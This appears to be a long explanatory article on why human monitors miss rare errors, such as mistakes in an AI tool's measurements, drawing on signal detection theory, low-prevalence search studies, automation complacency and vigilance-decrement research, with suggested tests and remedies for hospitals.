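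For routine work with roughly known costs, minimizing expected cost is the better starting point because it accounts for the error rate and uses improvements where they are worth most. Fixed limits make more sense when the law sets them, when reviewers have little time, or when one kind of harm is unacceptable under any trade-off. A hospital that prefers a fixed limit should still work out the implied cost of a miss and ask whether it would defend that number. It should then measure the monitor's actual criterion, since people often shift theirs only part of the way toward the ideal, as the listeners in Bustamante's experiment did.

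## Why monitors miss rare errors, and how to change it

When errors are rare, a monitor should need stronger evidence before reporting one. But people don't follow the best criterion closely, and rarity also affects how long and where they look.

### How expectation moves the criterion

In *Signal Probability and Vigilance* (1969), Baddeley and Colquhoun gave five groups the same 40-minute visual task, with targets on 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of trials. A row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and the target was a row in which one disk was slightly larger than the others. At that pace, the 2% group saw about 24 targets and the 36% group about 430. As targets became more frequent, people detected a larger share of them but also made more false reports. Baddeley and Colquhoun concluded that target frequency affected response bias (β) rather than sensitivity (d′).

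When hit and false alarm rates both rise, the criterion has become more liberal. Klein and Feltmate report that both rates rose, but they describe the change as a shift "from liberal to conservative as signal probability increased", which is backwards.

Later research on visual search agrees with the 1969 result. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a task with targets on 1–30% of trials and one with targets on 40–60%. People were more conservative when targets were rare, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in d′ was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. These standard deviations measure variation among people rather than units of evidence, so the 1.80 can't be compared directly with the ideal shift.

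The true average may also be smaller. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which is a sign of publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size. The tasks involved letters, shapes, everyday objects, simulated baggage and medical images, so applying the result to people who look for an AI's errors is an extrapolation.

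Rarity may sometimes reduce sensitivity too. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, asked 56 people to watch a stream of images and respond to any that stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images, and d′ was higher when targets were more frequent. People may attend more closely when they expect targets more often, which would help in a task like this, where a brief lapse of attention is enough to miss one.

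### Why the shift is too small

Bustamante's listeners adjusted their criterion to the frequency of targets, but not by enough. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests a possible reason: people may try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. If p is the share of cases that are errors, this strategy means

p(1 − H) = (1 − p)F,

which rearranges to

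pH + (1 − p)F = p.

The left side of the second equation is the share of all cases that the monitor reports. A monitor who balances her mistakes therefore reports errors as often as they occur. This target doesn't account for how well she can discriminate or how much harm each mistake does, though it may seem sensible. The table applies the strategy to a monitor with a d′ of 1.7.

| Error rate | c if she balances her mistakes | c for the most correct decisions | Errors caught if she balances her mistakes | Errors caught with the most correct decisions | Errors caught with the best criterion if a miss costs 20 false alarms |
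|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% | over 99% |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.29 | 53% | 33% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.57 | 2.70 | 24% | 3% | 46% |

At an error rate of 1%, the monitor has adjusted too little to the rarity of errors to maximize accuracy, which would require a stricter criterion. But if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, her criterion is already much too strict, and a hospital can see far too many misses.

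The balancing strategy is only a hypothesis, and there are other reasons to expect a sluggish criterion. A monitor rarely learns about the errors she missed, so she may misjudge how common they are. Her experience also gives her little reason to fine-tune her criterion, because the overall payoff changes slowly near the best setting. Payoffs seem to affect people less than prevalence does. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* set the two against each other and found that prevalence had the stronger effect on performance.

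### Searching less when targets are rare

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew wide attention to the problem in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In 2007 Wolfe and a larger group ran a series of experiments in which people searched simulated baggage for guns and knives. Caruso and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that the extra misses come mainly from a change in criterion, with little change in d′.

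Searchers also gave up sooner, so they may simply have been trading accuracy for speed. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested this by putting targets in 98% of the bags. If people merely hurried the more common answer, they should have said "present" unusually fast. They didn't, but they took much longer to say "absent" and made more false alarms. In a second experiment, the share of bags with targets rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to say "absent" changed with this share, while d′ and the time they took to say "present" did not.

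Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects both how much evidence a searcher needs before she calls an object a threat and when she stops searching. If she examines only 9 of the 12 objects in each bag, she will miss about a quarter of the threats, however willing she is to report them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked at fewer objects per bag when targets were rare, which is consistent with stopping earlier.

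A c calculated from whole bags combines these two decisions, so a tester who wants to separate them should record gaze and the time spent on each case the monitor passes. But quitting early cannot be the whole explanation. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied displays that people watch continuously, with no separate trials to quit.

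Some misses are motor errors. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that when targets were rare, searchers often noticed one but pressed "absent" too quickly, and that they could catch these mistakes if allowed to correct their last response. An undo button is a simple way to recover such errors, but it will not help a monitor who never looked at the target or who decided that it was harmless.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how expert mammographers read the same cancers during ordinary clinical work and in a set where cancer was common. They missed 30% in the clinic and 12% in the other set, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on the study. The miss rates alone are not enough to tell whether the criterion or sensitivity changed.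 In the meta-analysis, professionals and novices did not differ reliably in how far their criteria shifted.

A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognize. Still, a monitor who regularly catches an AI's wrong numbers may be poorly prepared for a kind of failure she has seen only once in a year.

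### Automation that seldom fails

The searchers in these studies had only one job, whereas people who supervise automation usually have others. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions. In the main condition, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group detected substantially fewer of the automation's failures than the other group.

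Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Each 10-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The automation caught 14 of them at its high setting and 9 at its low setting, leaving the person 2 or 7 to catch, each within 10 seconds. Participants knew the automation was imperfect, but the experimenters told them to focus on steering and fuel.

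Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they did the whole job by hand. With the automation on, the variable-reliability group's detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. In the last 20 minutes the automation stopped working, so both groups had to find every malfunction themselves. The constant-reliability group then improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the variable-reliability group.

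An ordinary prevalence effect would have made people with 2 failures per block miss a larger share of them than people with 7. The researchers found no significant difference between the two levels within the constant group, and concluded that the number of failures did not explain their results. This is weak evidence against a prevalence effect, because the comparison involved only part of a group of 24 people, some of whom had just two failures to detect in each block.

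### What "complacency" could mean

Parasuraman and his colleagues called the constant group's poor detection "complacency". The word could refer to a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity or less looking, any of which could lower the hit rate. Suppose a person monitoring gauges normally has a hit rate of .90 and a false-alarm rate of .05, and her hit rate then falls to .45.

| What has changed | H | F | Measured d′ | Measured c |
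|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal performance) | .90 | .05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| She demands more evidence | .45 | .001 | 2.93 | 1.59 |
| Errors look more like sound behavior to her | .45 | .05 | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| She looks only half the time | .45 | .025 | 1.83 | 1.04 |

In the last row, her ability to detect errors and her standard for reporting them are the same as before. She makes no reports while she is looking elsewhere, which halves both rates, so the formulas give a much lower sensitivity and a much stricter criterion. In the third row, c rises even though she demands as much evidence as before, because the midpoint between the two distributions has moved.

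False-alarm rates could separate these explanations if the test includes enough sound cases to tell a rate of .001 from .025. Eye tracking would be more direct. If the monitor still catches 90% of the failures that occur while she is looking at the right gauge, the problem is where she looks. If she looks at the gauge and still misses failures, confidence ratings can help show whether she doubted what she saw or saw nothing unusual.

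The 1993 study suggests that people miss failures because other tasks compete for their attention. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and variations in the automation's reliability made no difference. The failures were therefore visible, and expecting the automation to work did not stop people from reporting them. Detection suffered only when people also had to steer and manage fuel.

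Response times give another clue. Someone who checks a gauge every 5 seconds will find each 10-second malfunction after 2.5 seconds on average. If she checks every 20 seconds, she will find half of them, after 5 seconds on average. Less frequent glances should therefore have slowed the constant group's responses, but the 1992 experiment found no effect of reliability on response time. It would fit the results better if the group ignored the gauges for long stretches, or looked at them without taking in the readings.

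It is also debatable whether looking less was a mistake, since the participants had instructions to concentrate on their other tasks. A person who ignores a reliable machine to do something more useful is using her time well. To call her complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how often she should have looked. In the 1992 experiment, however, steering and fuel management did not differ significantly between groups, so the constant group does not seem to have gained anything by neglecting the gauges.

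### Inserting known errors

If monitors miss errors because they seldom see any, one remedy is to show them more. In the 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a long run of bags that rarely contained threats with a short burst in which half did. Searchers learned whether they were right after each bag in the burst, but got no feedback the rest of the time. They became more liberal and found more of the rare threats after the burst ended.

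Airports use threat image projection throughout the working day. The system, described in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, adds prerecorded images of weapons and bombs to the X-rays of real bags. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. The system also measures their performance, and a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard may have to retrain. It is less clear whether the system helps screeners detect real threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe this benefit only as a possibility, and tested the idea in the laboratory.

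Researchers asked 102 students to look for a target, the letter T, among L-shaped letters. The T appeared on 10% of 250 trials, and the students got no feedback. In another block, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback. These came either in a burst, with a T on half of them, or as single "probes" scattered among the other trials, each with a T. Both versions raised the hit rate on the 250 trials without feedback. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, and people took about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8 to decide that a target was absent.

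Becker and colleagues concluded that sensitivity had improved and the criterion had not moved. But with so few false alarms, a small criterion shift would be hard to detect. Someone with a false-alarm rate of .01 who raised her hit rate from .70 to .80 purely by adopting a more liberal criterion would make only about three more false alarms in the 225 trials without a target.

Their later experiments reveal more about how the probes work. One suggested that probes help mainly by making targets seem more common, rather than through feedback. When people searched for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the probes. Eye tracking showed that probes drew people's eyes toward items resembling the frequently probed letter, but did not change their criterion or how many items they inspected. A hospital whose probes are all wrong measurements may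 therefore get better at detecting wrong measurements but improve little at detecting omissions.

Inserted errors also take time to check. In a stream of 10,000 outputs with 100 natural errors, the hospital would have to add 1,000 more to raise the error rate to 10%. Suppose the monitor has a d′ of 1.7 and makes as many misses as false alarms. The extra errors would raise her detection of natural ones from 24% to 53%, and her false alarms from about 76 to 516. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 20, the total cost of false alarms and missed natural errors falls from about 1,610 units to 1,460. That saves 150 units, so adding the errors is worthwhile only if each of the 1,000 extra checks costs less than 0.15 units. If a miss costs 100 units, the saving rises to about 2,500, and each check can cost up to about 2.5 units.

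This calculation assumes that inserted errors change only her criterion. If they also improve where she looks, as in Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, the benefit could be larger. A second reader is an alternative to inserting errors, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

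### Feedback, rewards and instructions

Telling monitors whether each decision was right can make them more reluctant to report errors. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift toward a strict criterion was about one standard deviation larger with feedback after every trial than with no feedback. When errors are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that the monitor was right to pass a case, which reinforces her expectation that the next one is sound. Evidence on feedback summaries after each block of trials is too limited to guide policy, since all six estimates came from one publication.

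Without feedback, the criterion can become more liberal as targets become rarer. Levari and colleagues found that when people sorted items one at a time and one category became rarer, they began to include more borderline items in it. This happened with colored dots, threatening faces and unethical research proposals. In searches for road hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the conservative shift but did not produce a reliable liberal one. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the problem for monitors who seldom learn whether they were right. A monitor who judges whether an AI's answers are offensive or unfair could instead become stricter as the AI's behavior improves.

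False feedback can make people more liberal by exaggerating their misses. In one experiment described by Caruso and colleagues, researchers told searchers that some of their correct rejections were misses, and detection of rare targets improved. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* compared three groups of 20 people. The "Bad" group raised more false alarms than the control group, with no significant difference in d′ across the three groups. An employer that misled its staff this way would lose their trust when they found out, and until then they would be acting on a wrong error rate. With seeded errors, the employer can give honest feedback by showing monitors the errors they actually missed.

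Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. But an employer who pays for detections should also penalize false alarms, with the payment and penalty roughly in proportion to the real costs of a miss and a false alarm.

According to Becker and colleagues, the low-prevalence effect disappeared in the laboratory when researchers asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. But with this question, people pick an item on every trial, even when there is no target. When other researchers asked people to pick the likeliest item and then decide whether it was a target, the effect returned, so it seems to arise in the yes-or-no decision. An organization could have monitors rank cases by how suspicious they look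 and set the cutoff itself, though this would still need to be tested outside a letter search.

Other attempts to force a more thorough search have mostly failed. Researchers have shown people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, made them wait before answering, and split the display in half, but people still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. Recording searchers on video improved detection overall but did not change this gap.

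### Training, selection and workload

Experienced professionals show the same criterion shift as novices, so job experience alone does not correct it. Training can raise d′ if it teaches monitors what unfamiliar errors look like. It can change how readily they report errors only if it also teaches them the real error rate and the consequences of each kind of mistake, then lets them practice at that rate with enough seeded errors to check the result.

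Some people are better suited than others to monitoring for rare errors. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, four factors predicted better accuracy when targets appeared on 10% of trials: accuracy when targets appeared on 50% of trials, visual working memory capacity, vigilance and speed in shifting attention. More introverted people also tended to do better. Together these five factors explained more than half of the variation in accuracy. A formula fitted to one sample usually predicts less well in another, so an employer should test any formula based on these factors on its own monitors before using it in hiring.

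The 1993 results suggest changing the job of people who supervise automation. To keep them alert without making the system less reliable, an employer could simulate failures at irregular intervals or occasionally hand the task back to the person. The most effective change in that study was removing the other tasks, after which people caught failures efficiently whether or not reliability varied. This is expensive, because automating the gauges was meant to free the person for other work. An employer that cannot afford a dedicated monitor all day could use one during the periods when a missed failure would do the most harm.

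## Finding out why detection falls during a watch

A monitor often finds fewer errors late in a watch than at the start, even when errors are just as common and visible. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth began studying it in 1943, after British airborne radar operators had missed German submarines. He asked people to watch a clock hand that moved in regular jumps and to report the occasional double jump. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. In some harder tasks the decline begins within five minutes.

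### Four possible causes

Detection can fall for four reasons. The monitor's impressions may become noisier, which lowers her sensitivity. She may adopt a stricter criterion. She may lapse more often, so that more of her responses don't depend on the case. Or she may guess differently during lapses. A monitor who hasn't taken in a case can still flag it at random, and some of those guesses will be hits. As she learns that errors are rare, she may stop guessing "yes" and lose those hits.

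The formulas for d′ and c allow only for changes in sensitivity and bias, so lapses of attention look like a mixture of the two, as they did for the person who looked at her gauges only half the time. Suppose a monitor starts with a hit rate of .90 and a false-alarm rate of .10, so her d′ is 2.56 and her c is 0. If she later stops paying attention and gives no alarm on 30% of cases, but handles the rest as before, her rates fall to .63 and .07. Her measured d′ is then 1.81 and her c is 0.57.

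A change in guessing can mislead in another way. Suppose she is inattentive on 30% of cases throughout the watch, and at first flags half of those at random. Her hit and false-alarm rates are .78 and .22, which give a d′ of 1.54 and a c of 0. When she stops guessing, the rates fall to .63 and .07. Her measured d′ rises to 1.81, so she seems to have become more sensitive as well as stricter.

False-alarm rates can help to separate the causes, as in the gauge example, but only in a long test. Silent lapses that lower her hit rate to .63 also lower her false-alarm rate from .10 to .07, whereas the false-alarm rate would stay at .10 if errors had come to look more like sound cases. In 200 sound cases, she would raise about 14 false alarms at the lower rate and 20 at the higher, a difference that chance could easily produce.

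### The dispute over sensitivity

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory reported that the criterion became stricter during a watch while d′ stayed the same. But in a paper published the same year, J. F. Mackworth and Taylor asked people to look for brief pauses in the steady movement of a clock hand, and found that d′ fell. It fell even when people had to choose between alternatives, which kept their willingness to say "yes" from affecting the result.

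Klein and Feltmate point out that detections did not fall during Broadbent and Gregory's watches, so there was no decrement to explain. Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965, with a flash every 3.5 seconds and slightly brighter flashes as targets. They again found no loss of sensitivity, and suggested that such a loss occurs only in tasks that need difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate consider this unlikely. Mackworth and Taylor had found a loss at d′ values as high as 3 and as low as 1, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

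Pace is a more promising explanation. Mackworth and Taylor's participants responded about every five seconds, and Broadbent and Gregory's about once a minute or less. Mackworth later found that d′ for brighter flashes fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In a 1977 review of about 30 newer applications of the theory, Swets concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter. Sensitivity fell less often, and d′ dropped by about 20% when the loss was statistically significant.

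In 1979, Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only if events come quickly and the task loads memory. In what he called a successive task, people must remember a standard and compare each new event with it. In a simultaneous task, everything they need is present at once. He tested the idea with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute over three 15-minute blocks. In the successive task, people listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, and in the simultaneous task for a tone within a burst of noise. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but d′ fell only in the successive task at the faster rate.

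A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues concluded that sensitivity losses occurred in many more kinds of task than researchers had thought. The average effect was 0.71 across 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Fast successive tasks with sensory signals averaged 0.72, but fast simultaneous ones averaged 0.74, and even slow simultaneous ones averaged 0.91, though only seven conditions were of that last kind.

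The 0.71 is the drop in sensitivity divided by a measure of statistical variation within each study, so it does not show how many units of d′ people lost. Some of the studies also measured sensitivity with A′, which can fall when the criterion becomes stricter even if d′ is constant. The meta-analysis also could not separate a real loss of sensitivity from lapses. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett had raised the possibility of lapses in 1963, when they suggested studying how people decide whether to attend to the display.

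### Too few false alarms

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that scarce false alarms had made criterion shifts look like losses of sensitivity in many of these studies. They tested this with a 12-minute online task in which people responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. The other group also saw "lures", the names of creatures without four legs, as often as targets. When the calculation included every word, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become stricter. When they compared targets only with lures, which produced more false alarms, the group that saw them still became stricter but its d′ did not fall.

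Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues, in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, objected that scarce false alarms distort measures of bias as well as sensitivity, because both are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates. A researcher who dismisses the loss of sensitivity for this reason therefore can't accept the criterion shift without question. Fraulini and colleagues also argued that the usual formulas don't apply to a task with targets, lures and ordinary words, because it has three distributions of evidence and two criteria. They accepted that criterion shifts occur and may contribute to the decrement.

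The first objection is sound, and it applies to much of the earlier evidence on both sides. The second is weaker. People in the experiment only had to decide whether to respond, which requires one criterion, and comparing targets with the words most like them is a reasonable way to measure discrimination. However, the task may be a poor test of whether sensitivity falls, because it could show no loss simply by demanding little sensitivity. Gyles and colleagues point out that when categories are clear-cut, such as odd and even digits, mistakes probably come from guesses or slips instead of noisy evidence. The same may be true of deciding whether a duck has four legs.

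### Separating the causes with graded errors

A tester can separate the four causes by varying how obvious the errors are. Suppose the hospital's AI tool measures the width of each bleed, and a radiologist must flag any measurement that is off by more than 4 mm. The tester seeds measurements that are off by different amounts and plots the share she flags against the size of the discrepancy. This plot, called a psychometric curve, is usually S-shaped. If x is the size of the discrepancy,

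probability of a flag = (1 − λ) Φ[(x − k)/τ] + λg.

Here λ is the share of cases on which she lapses, and g is the probability that she flags a case during a lapse. On the other cases, she compares her impression of the discrepancy with a cutoff k, and τ is the standard deviation of the noise in that impression. The cutoff sets the curve's horizontal position, and the noise sets its slope. The curve levels off at λg at the bottom and at 1 − λ(1 − g) at the top, so the lapse rate is the bottom level plus the gap between the top level and 1.

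The table gives the percentage of measurements she would flag. At the start, her cutoff is 4 mm, her noise is 1.5 mm, and she lapses on 10% of cases and flags half of those. Each other row changes one of these values.

| Change during the watch | 0 mm | 2 mm | 4 mm | 6 mm | 8 mm | 12 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start of the watch) | 5 | 13 | 50 | 87 | 95 | 95 |
| Stricter criterion (cutoff of 5 mm) | 5 | 7 | 28 | 72 | 93 | 95 |
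| Lower sensitivity (noise of 3 mm) | 13 | 28 | 50 | 72 | 87 | 95 |
| More lapses (30% of cases) | 15 | 21 | 50 | 79 | 85 | 85 |
| No "yes" guesses during lapses | 0 | 8 | 45 | 82 | 90 | 90 |

A test with errors of only one size could not separate these causes. At 6 mm, a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity both reduce her flags from 87% to 72%. At 2 mm, lower sensitivity makes her flag more discrepancies, because her impressions are noisier, while a stricter criterion makes her flag fewer. At 12 mm, neither matters because anyone paying attention will see the error, so nearly all the misses come from lapses.

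A tester who uses this method needs some blatant errors. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns that mistakes on the easiest cases in a test can also come from low sensitivity if those cases aren't easy enough. They count as lapses only where the curve has levelled off. If the monitor misses fewer errors at 16 mm than at 12 mm, her 12 mm misses were not all lapses. A drifting criterion can cause a similar problem. If earlier cases influence her decisions, the average of her shifting curves approaches its limits slowly, and according to *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, this can look like lapsing in a standard fit.

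### What the curves have shown

*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared the first and last blocks of a visual task for 99 young adults. By the last block, the criterion was stricter, lapses were more frequent and sensitivity was lower. The stricter criterion accounted for most of the decline in detections.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the first two changes but not the third. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance*, fitted curves to existing data from 553 people who had watched for an arrow slightly above or below its usual position. They attributed the decline to a stricter criterion and more lapses, whereas an earlier analysis of data from this task, using A′, had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity. They suggest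 that McCarley and Yamani's participants lost sensitivity because they had to remember a standard, and their memory of it became less accurate. This agrees with the half of Parasuraman's rule that concerns memory.

Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, ran two online experiments with 102 and 192 people. As the watch went on, people adopted a stricter criterion, lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often, but their sensitivity showed no robust change. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a newer study of 356 people, used a fast pace and noisy images to make a loss of sensitivity more likely. It found the same three changes and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. It also reanalyzed data from an earlier study and concluded that the loss reported there came from fitting the wrong model.

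In a later study, Gyles and colleagues used numbers so that eyesight would not limit performance. They asked people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers watching activity on four servers. Four three-digit readings appeared every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, both with a standard deviation of 20, and 20% of the sets were malicious. A person could reach a d′ of at most 1 by judging from a single reading, or 2 by averaging all four.

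Among the 180 people in the analysis, the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7% between the first and last four minutes, and the share of lapses on which they guessed "yes" fell from 70% to 56%. The noise in their estimates of the average also fell, from 8.7 to 8.0, so they became slightly better at the task, perhaps through practice. More lapses and fewer "yes" guesses would have lowered the hit rate by about 1.4 percentage points, and the reduced noise would have raised it by about 1, so the changes nearly cancelled out. The observed hit rate fell by 1 point, too little to distinguish from no change.

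The cutoff barely moved, probably because the instructions had told people that normal activity averaged below 500 and malicious activity above it. They could remember a number instead of relying on a vague impression of what was suspicious. A written cutoff might also keep a monitor's criterion steady in other jobs where the evidence is a number.

This study may understate the decline in real monitoring because it lasted only 12 minutes and one set in five was malicious. Gyles and colleagues compare it with another number task that had signals on at most 2% of trials, where the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first and second six minutes. They also excluded 20 people whose d′ was below 0.25 in any block, possibly including some whose performance had collapsed. The guess rate is also puzzling, because inattentive people would have little reason to press the key more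 often than not. Some of the apparent lapses may have been late key presses that the program credited to the next set.

### Requiring an answer to every case

Researchers cannot always vary the strength of the errors. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) proposes making a short task produce more false alarms, for example by changing the instructions or rewards. In the chosen task, people watch a stream of images and report those that stay on the screen slightly longer than the rest. Detection falls within about three minutes, so researchers can measure the decline several times in one session. However, because targets are rare, the task provides little information about how performance changes from moment to moment.

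Skinner and colleagues' 2025 experiment on target frequency used this kind of task, and people pressed a key only when they saw a target. Over time d′ fell and c rose. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), people had to judge every image as short or long. Over time c rose, but d′ did not detectably change. People also left more images unanswered as time passed, but these omissions did not explain the criterion shift.

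The different response rules could explain the different results. When no response is taken as "no", a lapse counts as a miss or a correct rejection, and measured sensitivity falls. Requiring an answer to every case can make a lapse appear as an omission, which the researcher can count separately, but it doesn't reveal when a monitor presses "short" without looking. The experiments also used different image durations, which could have contributed to the difference.

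### Drivers of automated cars

Drivers who supervise an automated car also have to keep watching for rare hazards, which the automation may not handle. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles (2018)* had people watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. In a follow-up study, drivers detected hazards less well as the drive went on and when the monitoring was more demanding. Eric Greenlee, who led the follow-up, said in Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that drivers were not staying alert and ready to take over, and that this got worse with time.

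A decline in detected hazards could have any of the four causes. A driver might stop noticing hazards, or might notice them but become less willing to call them dangerous. To tell these apart, a simulator study should include many harmless events that resemble hazards, such as cars waiting safely at a junction, and report how often drivers respond to these harmless events at each stage of the drive.

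Response times alone would not show why detection falls. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues recorded them on real roads, in four partially automated cars from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan, over eight consecutive periods. Such measurements can show whether drivers respond more slowly, but Klein and Feltmate note that lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion should both slow responses, and a driver who is thinking about something else may also respond late. The number-monitoring study gives better evidence of how the causes combine because it measured hits and false alarms, although its participants were only pretending to supervise a network.

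### Breaks, interruptions and feedback

Mackworth found that a half-hour break or a telephone call could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock for double jumps and pressed buttons when lights flashed. As time passed without interruptions, they detected fewer jumps and responded more slowly to the lights. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both declines.

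People in that experiment were also best at detecting jumps and avoiding false reports when they were responding quickly to the lights. A change in criterion alone cannot improve both, so the breaks may have helped by keeping people alert. If so, breaks would do less for a monitor whose only problem is a stricter criterion.

Very short pauses may not be enough to keep sensitivity from falling. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) gave 595 students a nine-minute task in which they looked for a zero among similar characters. Everyone had a 10-second pause about every minute and a half. Half the students also saw a score for the block they had just finished, equal to the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Measured sensitivity fell substantially in the group that had only pauses. In the feedback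 group, it was about the same in the last block as in the first, partly because it had risen after the first score.

A second experiment, with 99 students and twice as many trials, also found a smaller decline with feedback. A third, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit. Robison and colleagues compared students across experiments and found that feedback helped students with lower scores on reasoning tests the most. They had not planned this analysis, and the experiments also differed in university and testing conditions, so an employer shouldn't use this result to decide who gets feedback.

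Robison and colleagues see the first two results as evidence against resource depletion theory, which holds that watching uses up a limited supply of mental energy that only rest can restore. Under that theory, a score should not slow the decline, because it does not provide rest. They prefer the view that people gradually give more of their attention to other thoughts, and that feedback draws it back to the task. If so, feedback should reduce lapses, but the experiments could not measure lapses separately because they did not vary how visible the targets were.

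### Diagnosing a decline on the job

To find out why a monitor misses more errors late in a shift, a hospital should insert test cases throughout the shift, keeping the same mix of sound cases and errors of four or five sizes, from borderline to obvious. The monitor should flag or pass every case, and the system should record unanswered cases separately from passes. The early period used for comparison should be short, because much of the decline may otherwise occur within it. The later period should not be the last few minutes of the shift, because monitors sometimes improve when they know the end is near.

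| Change from early to late in the watch | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| She misses more borderline errors and raises fewer false alarms, but still catches blatant errors | Stricter criterion | A written cutoff, the true error rate, and feedback on seeded errors |
| She misses more moderate errors and flags more small, acceptable discrepancies | Lower sensitivity | A slower pace, clearer displays, and a reference example beside each case |
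| She misses blatant errors or leaves more cases unanswered | More lapses | Breaks, job rotation or shorter watches |
| Her flags on blatant errors and on plainly sound cases fall by the same number of percentage points | Fewer "yes" guesses | No separate remedy, but treat the lapses behind the guesses |

If more than one row applies, the hospital should fit the full curve to see how much each cause contributes. Of the remedies in the table, breaks have the longest record, though the early studies rarely showed which cause the breaks had treated. The advice for low sensitivity comes mainly from Parasuraman's finding about pace and memory, and few studies have tested it in real monitoring jobs. A reference example is worth trying first because it is easy to provide. Slowing the pace has a larger drawback, because a monitor who spends twice as long on each case checks half as many.

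Blatant errors are the most useful seeds for detecting lapses, but the hospital would need about 140 in the early period and 140 in the late one to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 15%. A monitor who saw two in each period of every shift would need 70 shifts to reach that number. A hospital that wants an answer sooner can combine data from several monitors in a hierarchical model, which will show whether lapses are a general problem before it shows who lapses most.

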